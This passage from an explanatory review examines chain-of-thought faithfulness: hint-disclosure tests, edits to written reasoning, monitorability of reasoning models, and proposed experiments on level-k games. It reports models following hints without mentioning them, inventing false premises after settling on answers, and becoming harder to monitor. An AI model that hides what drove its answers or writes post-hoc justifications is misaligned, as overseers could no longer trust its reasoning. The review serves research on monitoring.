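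The choice of judge may also explain part of why Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier 39 percent. In *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had two models judge the same R1 texts. The older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave a rate close to the original, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one. The texts have no correct labels, so nobody can say which judge was right. The choice of judge cannot explain why R1 also switched to wrong hinted answers far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported.

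The Redwood study covered 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every model followed some wrong hints, although Anthropic had written in its safety documents that its recent models hardly used hints any more, which would make the test uninformative. All 30 were also more likely to disclose a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

Part of that gap comes from how the test identifies influence. It treats a correct hint as an influence only if the model first got the question wrong, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without help. In those cases, written reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate. When the researchers removed questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without the hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

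GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. However, all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models provide only a summary of their reasoning, so the judge may have missed mentions that appeared only in the full text. A person designed the experiments and an automated research system ran them. The designer estimated a roughly 85 percent chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

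A researcher who studied only a model's final responses would miss the influence of most hints, even when the full reasoning is available. In a rougher analysis based only on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the difference as suppression, but a short final response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

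### Changing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited a model's reasoning in four ways and left the question unchanged. They did not use games, but the beauty contest can illustrate the edits. Suppose a model writes, "People will say 50 on average. Two thirds of 50 is 33", and answers 33.

| Edit | Text the model receives | What would show that the text matters |
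| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut it short | "People will say 50 on average." | The answer changes |
| Insert an error and let the model continue | "People will say 50 on average. Two thirds of 50 is 23." | The answer becomes 23 |
| Reword it | "The average will be about 50, and 33 is two thirds of that." | The answer changes, which would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information |
| Replace it with dots | "... ... ..." | The model loses whatever it gained from writing the steps |

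Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. To measure the effect of shortening the text, they cut it after each sentence in turn. Write $m(x)$ for the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction $x$ of its text. Their score is the area above this curve,

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1-m(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

A score of 0 means the model would have given the same answer at every point, even before it wrote anything. A similar score was computed for inserted errors. Five of the eight sets show the range of results.

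| Questions | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Score for cutting | Score for errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

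The model's answers to algebra problems often depended on its written reasoning, while its answers to easy science questions almost never did. On the logic questions, the written reasoning affected many answers but hardly improved accuracy. Researchers therefore can't use the gain in accuracy from written reasoning to measure how much a model relies on it.

Rewording the reasoning had little effect, which is evidence against the exact wording carrying hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, which is evidence that the model did not simply benefit from more computation before it answered. Both results come from a 2023 model that had no training in long reasoning or in using dots.

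*CRoS* (October 2026) points out that an answer can also change after a cut because cutting a text removes information as well as reasoning. If the missing sentence contained an intermediate result, the model may have to guess. In its experiments, models were rewarded during training when their answers changed after a cut. They learned to write shorter, less informative texts that often failed to derive the answer, so they appeared to depend more on their reasoning while explaining less. Models rewarded for following inserted errors explored fewer alternatives and corrected themselves less.

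An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. If the model reads "two thirds of 50 is 23" and continues "wait, that should be 33", it has clearly used the text even though its answer hasn't changed. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore distinguish three outcomes: the model ignores the error and gives the right answer, corrects the error openly, or follows it to a wrong answer. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model.

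| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Reached a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Academic subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The errors in school mathematics were wrong numbers and operations, while those in the other two sets were misleading statements, so the kind of error might have caused the difference. To check this, Jia and Mu inserted wrong numbers into hard arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers was 64.5 percent, about 16 times the share in school mathematics.

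The content of the inserted error probably caused many of the wrong answers, because continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words than those in which the model ignored the error. Any inserted text, whatever its content, might also lead a model to a wrong answer on a question that is hard for it.

The first two outcomes are hard to tell apart. The share of correct answers classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the judge's instructions. The count of wrong answers does not depend on those instructions, so it is more reliable. Inserted errors led to wrong answers less often in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which Jia and Mu attribute to the checking that such models learn in training. An unchanged answer from a reasoning model is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored its written reasoning.

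A model can also depend on a piece of reasoning without disclosing its influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into the chains of thought of several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and this reliably changed their answers. The models seldom mentioned the influence of the inserted reasoning, and almost never did when it was extreme. They would therefore look unfaithful if measured by disclosure rate, even though an intervention test would show that the text affected their answers.

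### Can a chain of thought explain an answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning cannot show what produced an answer without further checks. They call a text faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the text discloses all the relevant causes. This definition is stricter than requiring a text to describe what produced the answer, since an accurate account of a mistaken calculation would fail the soundness condition.

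Besides the hint tests, errors that disappear without comment can suggest that the written reasoning did not fully produce the answer. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next step. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text. Researchers also traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations, but described a different method when asked how it had found the answer. However, it gave that description after answering, so the description is weak evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

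Barez and colleagues argue that researchers often treat written reasoning as an explanation without testing it. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought did so. They don't require the reasoning to match the internal computation step for step, and they think it can be useful even when it is incomplete.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and reject the idea that the text is reasoning. They call the output that a model produces before its solution "intermediate tokens". In their view, these tokens may improve the solution by making a correct continuation more likely, even if the steps don't mean what a reader takes them to mean. Training usually rewards a correct final answer and ignores the steps. Models also learn from human writing, so they may produce phrases such as "wait a minute" by imitation. Passages that read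 like reasoning may occur, but only by accident, and the paper advises users to check the solution rather than the steps.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on mazes, the correct paths through them, and the records of a standard search algorithm that had found those paths. The records follow a strict format, so a program can check every step. Even models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search followed by a correct path. Other models, trained on records that belonged to different mazes, solved about as many mazes as those trained on the right records. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed matching and mismatched records, so consistency in the records may matter more than whether they describe the right maze.

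Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result for Llama and Qwen models that they fine-tuned to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect steps did even better than those trained on correct ones.

These experiments show that a model can benefit from writing steps unrelated to the problem, so improved accuracy is not evidence that the steps are sound. But the researchers deliberately trained these models to write irrelevant or incorrect steps, so the results don't show whether other models use the content of their text. The experiments with inserted errors show that some models do, at least on hard problems. Kambhampati and colleagues have a stronger case against taking readable text at face value than against using text as evidence at all.

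*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection to the sceptics. A model performs many computations in parallel, and any account in ordinary language has to leave most of them out, so a text that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. The paper also warns that if developers optimise for disclosure rates, models may learn to mention hints without describing more accurately what determined their answers. Whether an omission matters depends on the purpose of the text. Leaving out a hint that determined the answer is a serious omission, even if every calculation in the text is correct.

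### When a model has to write things down

Most hints in these tests are easy to use. If the prompt gives the answer as C, a model can choose C without writing anything about the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). One is a short piece of code whose result is the answer. Another is an email exchange containing a brainteaser, and the reader must solve it and add four to the solution.

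METR first measured how likely each model was to solve a clue without a chain of thought, and classified the clue as requiring one if the chance was 1 percent or less. It then paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so lucky guesses were unlikely. A model that answered correctly when given the clue had therefore almost certainly used it.

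METR found that of 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, only three plausibly contained neither the main steps of the calculation nor a mention of the clue. This standard is looser than requiring the model to disclose the clue, because showing the calculation is enough. For example, a text passes if the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, and then answers 23, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models often failed even with complex clues.

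The result is partly built into the design, because a model that can't solve a clue without writing has to write something that helps. The informative finding is that people and other models could read what it wrote. OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2 percent of the runs in which it hadn't. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. The results held up against modest attempts to prompt the models to hide their reasoning.

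Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) extended a similar experiment from Google's Gemini models to 11 models from six families. Simple hints gave the answer directly, while complex ones had to be worked out, for example by turning letters into numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by 4. With simple hints, the share of answers that followed the hint without mentioning it was 3 to 38 percentage points above the rate without hints, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points. Models may have ignored complex hints because they couldn't solve them or because they worked on the question itself instead, so the small increase doesn't prove that models would always write down the reasoning needed to use a complex hint.

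Dhoot also measured how much each model needed to write, as

$$\text{need for writing}=\text{accuracy with written reasoning}-\text{accuracy when answering at once}.$$

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use hints that involved multiplying large numbers without writing out their work, while most of the other models could not. A task that forces one model to show its work may not force a more capable one to do so. But whether a model needed to write out its work did not reliably predict whether it would disclose the hint. Even when models could have worked out a hint without writing, they followed it without mentioning it in fewer than 30 percent of cases. Dhoot suggests that training may have given them a habit of writing down their steps, which different training could remove.

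In its *Safety overview* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its behaviour was harder to detect from its chain of thought.

### Applying the tests to level-k games

The experiments in this section used exam questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and mazes, and none used a level-k game. It is uncertain how far their results apply to strategic reasoning. A model's disclosure rate for one kind of hint cannot be assumed to hold for its predictions about an opponent.

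The ring game would suit an intervention test. Suppose a model writes 20, 17, 14, 11 and answers 18. A researcher could change 14 to 15, remove everything after it and let the model continue. The best reply to 15 is 12, and the best reply to 12 is 19, so a model that works from its text should write 12 and answer 19. If it still answers 18 without commenting on the change, the altered step probably did not determine its move. The researcher should also ask for an immediate answer in separate trials, to find out whether the model needs to write the sequence.

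Because 15 is not the best reply to 17, the model might correct the mistake. The beauty contest avoids this problem because a researcher can change the starting belief from 50 to 60 without introducing an error. A model that takes one step from the new belief should answer 40. If it still answers 33, it may be repeating a familiar solution.

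## How unfaithful text distorts an estimate of depth

Unfaithful text can make a model's reasoning look deeper or shallower than it was. The error is the difference between the text-based level and the number of steps the model actually took to choose its move. Researchers can't observe that number, so they often compare the text-based level with the choice-based level. This comparison reveals only some kinds of error.

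### The answer comes first

Suppose a model has memorized 22 as an answer to the beauty contest with p = 2/3. It selects this number first and then writes the steps 50, 33, 22. The text-based level is 2, which is too high because the model took none of these steps to reach 22. The choice-based level is also 2, so comparing the two levels would not reveal the error.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs that five small models often settled on answers to yes-or-no questions before reasoning in writing. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity just before the written reasoning began. On most tasks, when one run ended in "yes" and another in "no", the probes correctly identified which was which more than 90 percent of the time. They were less accurate on logic problems, where written reasoning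 helped the models most.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer. Some models invented a false premise to support it, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. Others wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

In a beauty contest, only some of these inventions would produce a gap. If a model has settled on 33, claiming that it started at 75, as in Ines's third text, would produce a gap, but claiming that it started at 50 would not. There would also be a gap if the model wrote 50, 33, 22 and then answered 33.

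A better test is to interrupt the model and ask for its answer early. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. On questions that mostly require recall, the early answers often matched the final ones well before another model could predict the final answer from the text. On hard science questions, this gap almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1 and roughly halved for GPT-OSS. A beauty contest with p = 2/3 is probably closer to a recall question, and the ring game closer to a hard science question.

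Probes are less reliable for this purpose, because they may detect the number the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined a small Qwen model just before it named a wrong candidate on the way to a correct answer. Their probe identified that candidate 97 percent of the time, but the final answer only 22 percent of the time, barely above chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to detect than the candidate. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking probes against the answers a model gives when asked directly, and against interventions.

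Models don't always settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* measured a 14-billion-parameter model's preferred move after every sentence of its reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The move typically became final only 98 percent of the way through the text.

### Steps the model does not write

Suppose a model in the ring game faces level-5 opponents, writes only "I'll choose 12", and is right. If it worked out the six steps internally, a text-based level of 0 is too low. The choice-based level of 6 suggests that the text leaves out reasoning, but the model could also have chosen 12 by luck or by following an unrelated rule. Correct moves against opponents at many levels would make luck implausible. The researcher can also require immediate answers to test whether the model can do the calculation without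 writing.

When the text omits steps, how far the estimated level falls depends on the coding method. If the model writes "they will choose 15, so I'll choose 12", Zhang and Sarkar would assign level 6, because 15 is the level-5 move. A coder who credits only the steps in the text would assign a much lower level. Zhang and Sarkar's method is less sensitive to missing steps, but it also gives full credit to a model that guessed 15.

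Models can hold relevant information that they don't write down. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers could read the word "exploit" from the model's internal activity some 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote it, but a related word is not a step of reasoning. To test whether such information affects moves, Sobotka and colleagues pushed models' internal estimates of an opponent towards a different strategy. In repeated games, this had some influence, but not much. It brought play closer to the expected response in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance.

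### Steps the model does not use

A model might write 50, 33, 22 and then choose 33 out of habit. The text-based level of 2 then overestimates the level at which the model acted, although it may well be capable of two steps. The gap between the written level and the chosen level reveals a problem here, but a similar gap can be harmless if the model expects the others to stop after fewer steps and doesn't write that down. If the habit produces 22 instead, there is no gap. An intervention test can detect the unused steps whether the habit produces 33 or 22.

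*Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026) uses prompts built around a model's beliefs, desires and intentions, and reports that they revealed inconsistencies that weren't visible from poor play alone.

A long text may also contain steps that the model later abandoned. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, some opponents copied the model's previous move. In 94.6 percent of the rounds that the model ended with a wrong belief about such an opponent, it had held the right belief earlier in the text. A coder who credits every correct step would overestimate the reasoning behind the final move. Zhang and Sarkar avoid this by extracting the model's final belief.

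### Summaries and trained text

When a commercial model returns only a summary of its reasoning, the level estimated from the text can be too low or too high. A summary such as "I considered what others might do and chose 22" omits both steps of reasoning, so the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the program that writes the summary adds a derivation that the model never wrote.

Without the full text, the researcher can't tell which error occurred, so the level is close to uninformative. A gap in the summary doesn't help much either, because the model itself may have left out the step. Researchers can estimate the typical error by summarising an open model's full reasoning and having coders assess both the original and the summary. The result would apply to a commercial model only if its summaries worked in a similar way, which its developer could check.

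Training can also change the text without changing the play. If developers reward a model for showing its steps, its text-based level may rise even though it chooses the same moves as before, and rewarding short answers may lower that level. To test for this, a researcher would need to compare the model before and after this training, on games that neither version has seen. If the two versions make similar moves but their text-based levels differ, the training has probably changed how the model writes more than how it plays.

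### A remembered 22

A researcher can separate calculation from memory by changing the game. Suppose a model wrote 50, 33, 22 and chose 22 when p was 2/3. If the researcher then sets p to 0.6, one step from 50 gives 30 and two steps give 18. The next table shows the possible combinations of old and new numbers.

| Steps in the text | Move | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 30, 18 | 18 | The model did the calculation for this game, either in the text or before writing it |
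| 50, 33, 22 | 22 | It reproduced the familiar answer along with the familiar explanation |
| 50, 30, 18 | 22 | It wrote the right steps but took its move from memory |
| 50, 33, 22 | 18 | It calculated the move without writing the calculation, then added a familiar explanation |
| None | 18 | It calculated without writing, or reached 18 in some other way |
| None | 22 | It remembered 22, or reached it in some other way |

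The researcher has to compare the numbers themselves, because these differences cannot be seen from the levels. Matching each choice to the nearest level would give a choice-based level of 2 in every row, since 22 is closer to 18 than to 30. A coder who simply counts steps would also assign level 2 to the texts in the first four rows. The two levels would therefore agree in those rows, although in three of them the text, the move or both belong to the old game.

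Even a move of 22 could come from reasoning rather than memory. Two steps from a starting belief of 61 lead to 22, and so does one step from 37. People averaged about 37 in Nagel's game, so 22 would be the right choice if they did so again. A further trial with p = 0.8 would separate these explanations. Two steps from 61 would then give 39, one step from 37 would give about 30, and a remembered answer would still be 22.

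The researcher can also change the range of numbers. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains beauty contests with an adjustable p and upper limit, and cover stories about stock-market sentiment and a streaming show. With an upper limit of 80 and p = 0.6, two steps from the midpoint give 14.4, well away from 22.

The prompt should not accidentally supply a new starting point. One prompt Kader and Lee used contains a worked example in which the average is 20 and the winning number is 14. A model might start from that 20 instead of forming its own expectation.

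If a model writes 50, 30, 18 and chooses 18, the match between its text and its choice is only limited evidence of strategic reasoning. The model may have remembered the rule "start at 50 and multiply by p twice" and applied it without thinking about the other players. This result would fit Teo's idea that models retrieve a level if the model retrieves the number of steps and then does fresh arithmetic.

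*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changes the payoffs of well-known games so that the published behaviour is no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and a rejection normally leaves both with nothing. In the changed version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40. Of twelve models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold at 40. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.

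Bin Tareaf also changed the 11–20 game so that the bonus goes to a player who requests more than the other. The best reply to 20 is then another 20, so anyone who starts from 20 should request 20 at every level. This version can expose a model that repeats the old answer of 17, but it can't measure how deeply a model reasons. Changing p avoids this problem because each level still has its own number.

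### When agreement adds nothing

Two measures that agree are more convincing than one only if they can be wrong separately. Suppose half of all players are at level 1 and half at level 2. The choice-based level and the text-based level are each right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 players, both levels are right for 64, both are wrong for 4, and they disagree for 32. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

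$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}=\frac{0.64}{0.68}\approx 0.94.$$

Now suppose the model writes each text to match its move. The text-based level is then wrong whenever the choice-based level is wrong, so the two always agree but are still right only 80 percent of the time. The text adds no information about depth beyond what the choice provides. The middle row of the table shows the result when the model writes half of its texts this way.

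| How the model writes its texts | The two levels agree | They are right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All independently of the move | 68% | 94% |
| Half to match the move | 84% | 86% |
| All to match the move | 100% | 80% |

In this example, agreement becomes more common as it becomes less informative. But accurate measures also agree often. Two independent measures that are each right 95 percent of the time would agree for about 90 percent of players, and would almost always be right when they did. So we can't tell from the rate alone whether two measures agree because they are accurate or because one depends on the other. The same is true of the close agreement that Zhang and Sarkar found, which shows mainly that the models' moves were best responses to their stated beliefs.

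Probing a model's internal activity doesn't automatically provide a third, independent measure of depth. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activity recorded after the model has written its explanation may contain information copied from that explanation. Probing before the model writes its first word avoids this problem but can't detect reasoning that happens during the writing.

### Safeguards from the human experiments

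Coding a model's text before seeing its move is easy, and Zhang and Sarkar did so. A stricter version would also delete the final number from the reasoning. Hiding the move keeps the coder from adjusting the level to fit it, but the model may still have adjusted the text to fit the move.

Recording a lower and an upper bound is also useful for models, but the lower bound on a model's text may not apply to how it chose its move. If a model copied two correct steps from its training data, the lowest level consistent with its text is 2, while the lowest level consistent with how it chose its move is 0. A lower bound is therefore more informative in an unfamiliar game, where such copying is less likely.

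Wang and colleagues allowed blank fields, and researchers who assign levels to texts can do the equivalent by recording why a text has no level. Zhang and Sarkar record separately whether a model's number matches no level, matches several levels, or is missing from the text. Researchers should report how often each of these happens alongside any rate of agreement.

The payment for a convincing message is the hardest safeguard to transfer to a model. A researcher can tell a model that it has a teammate and will share a prize, but the model receives no money. Its training may already have rewarded text that readers like, and that probably matters more than a prize described in the prompt.

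Developers could reward explanations that help a reader predict the same model's moves in other versions of the game. An explanation written to fit a guess of 22 would be of little use when p changed to 0.6. But a model could learn to write a simple rule and follow it only in the games that the reward covers, so the researcher would have to keep some games out of training.

Testing whether asking for reasons changes how a player chooses is much easier with models than with people, because the same model can play thousands of times in fresh conversations, with and without written reasoning. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, did this with three open-weight models in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

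When the models answered immediately, the order and labels of the options in the prompt strongly affected their choices. Gemma 4 chose the first option in 78 percent of its replies, and Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z instead of W. With written reasoning, the order mattered mainly when the payoffs gave the player who wanted to match no reason to prefer either option. When one of that player's prizes was eight times the basic amount, the reasoning models chose the option that could win it in at least 95 percent of replies. People do nearly the same, although in equilibrium that player would choose each option half the time.

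A similar difference in a human experiment would suggest that the request had distorted the players' normal reasoning. People can still think silently, but a model that must answer at once may be unable to do the calculation. A closer equivalent of the human control would let the model reason in both conditions and ask it to justify its choice in only one. Comparing reasoning with immediate answers is still useful because it shows whether the model needs the text.

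### Editing one step

The strongest evidence that a model uses its written steps would come from changing one step and correctly predicting the model's new move. In the ring game, most such edits insert a mistake that the model may correct, but one choice of starting point avoids this problem.

Suppose the prompt states that level-0 players choose 10. A level-1 player who expects 10 from both neighbours can choose 17, which earns 17 plus a bonus of 3, or 20, which earns 20 without a bonus. Both are best responses, and they lead to different sequences.

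| Level | If level-1 players choose 17 | If level-1 players choose 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 |
| 4 | 18 | 11 |

A model facing level-3 opponents should therefore choose 18 if it wrote 17 for level 1, and 11 if it wrote 20. A researcher can swap these two numbers without introducing an error.

1. Ask the model to write one number for each level and then choose its move. Keep the runs with a correct sequence from either column.
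2. Change 17 to 20, or 20 to 17. Remove everything after the changed number and let the model continue.
3. In a control group, cut the text at the same place but keep the original number. This shows how often the move changes without an edit.
4. In separate trials, ask for the move immediately, with no written steps.

If the model works from its text, changing 17 to 20 should change its move from 18 to 11, and the opposite edit should change its move from 11 to 18. Testing both directions rules out a general tendency to choose lower numbers after an interruption. If the model continues with 17 and 14 after the first edit but still chooses 18, it has written steps that it didn't use. If it writes that 17 and 20 pay the same and returns to 17, it has read the edited step, but the trial can't show whether it would have calculated from that step.

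A successful prediction would not show whether the model needed the written reasoning to reach its answer. In a task about spotting anachronisms, Cox and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20 percent of any model's answers, while replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of every model's answers. The models mostly didn't need the text, but they often followed it when it was wrong. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found that models' moves responded strongly to beliefs placed in the prompt.

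The experiment therefore needs the immediate answers. If the model rarely finds 18 or 11 without writing but reliably follows the edited sequence, it probably relies on the written steps to choose its move, and the text-based level of 4 has good support in this game. If the model also succeeds without writing, the edit shows only that the text can influence the move.

The closest published experiment appears to be the one on the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers removed each sentence from the model's reasoning in turn and measured how much its predictions for the later text changed. This can show that a sentence matters, but it doesn't predict a particular new move. The prisoner's dilemma also has only two moves, so a model could easily switch to the expected one by chance, whereas a random choice in the ring would be right one time in 20.

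Researchers could run the ring experiment on open-weight models such as Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which Zhang and Sarkar have already tested in that game. For models that return only a summary of their reasoning, the developer would have to make the edit.
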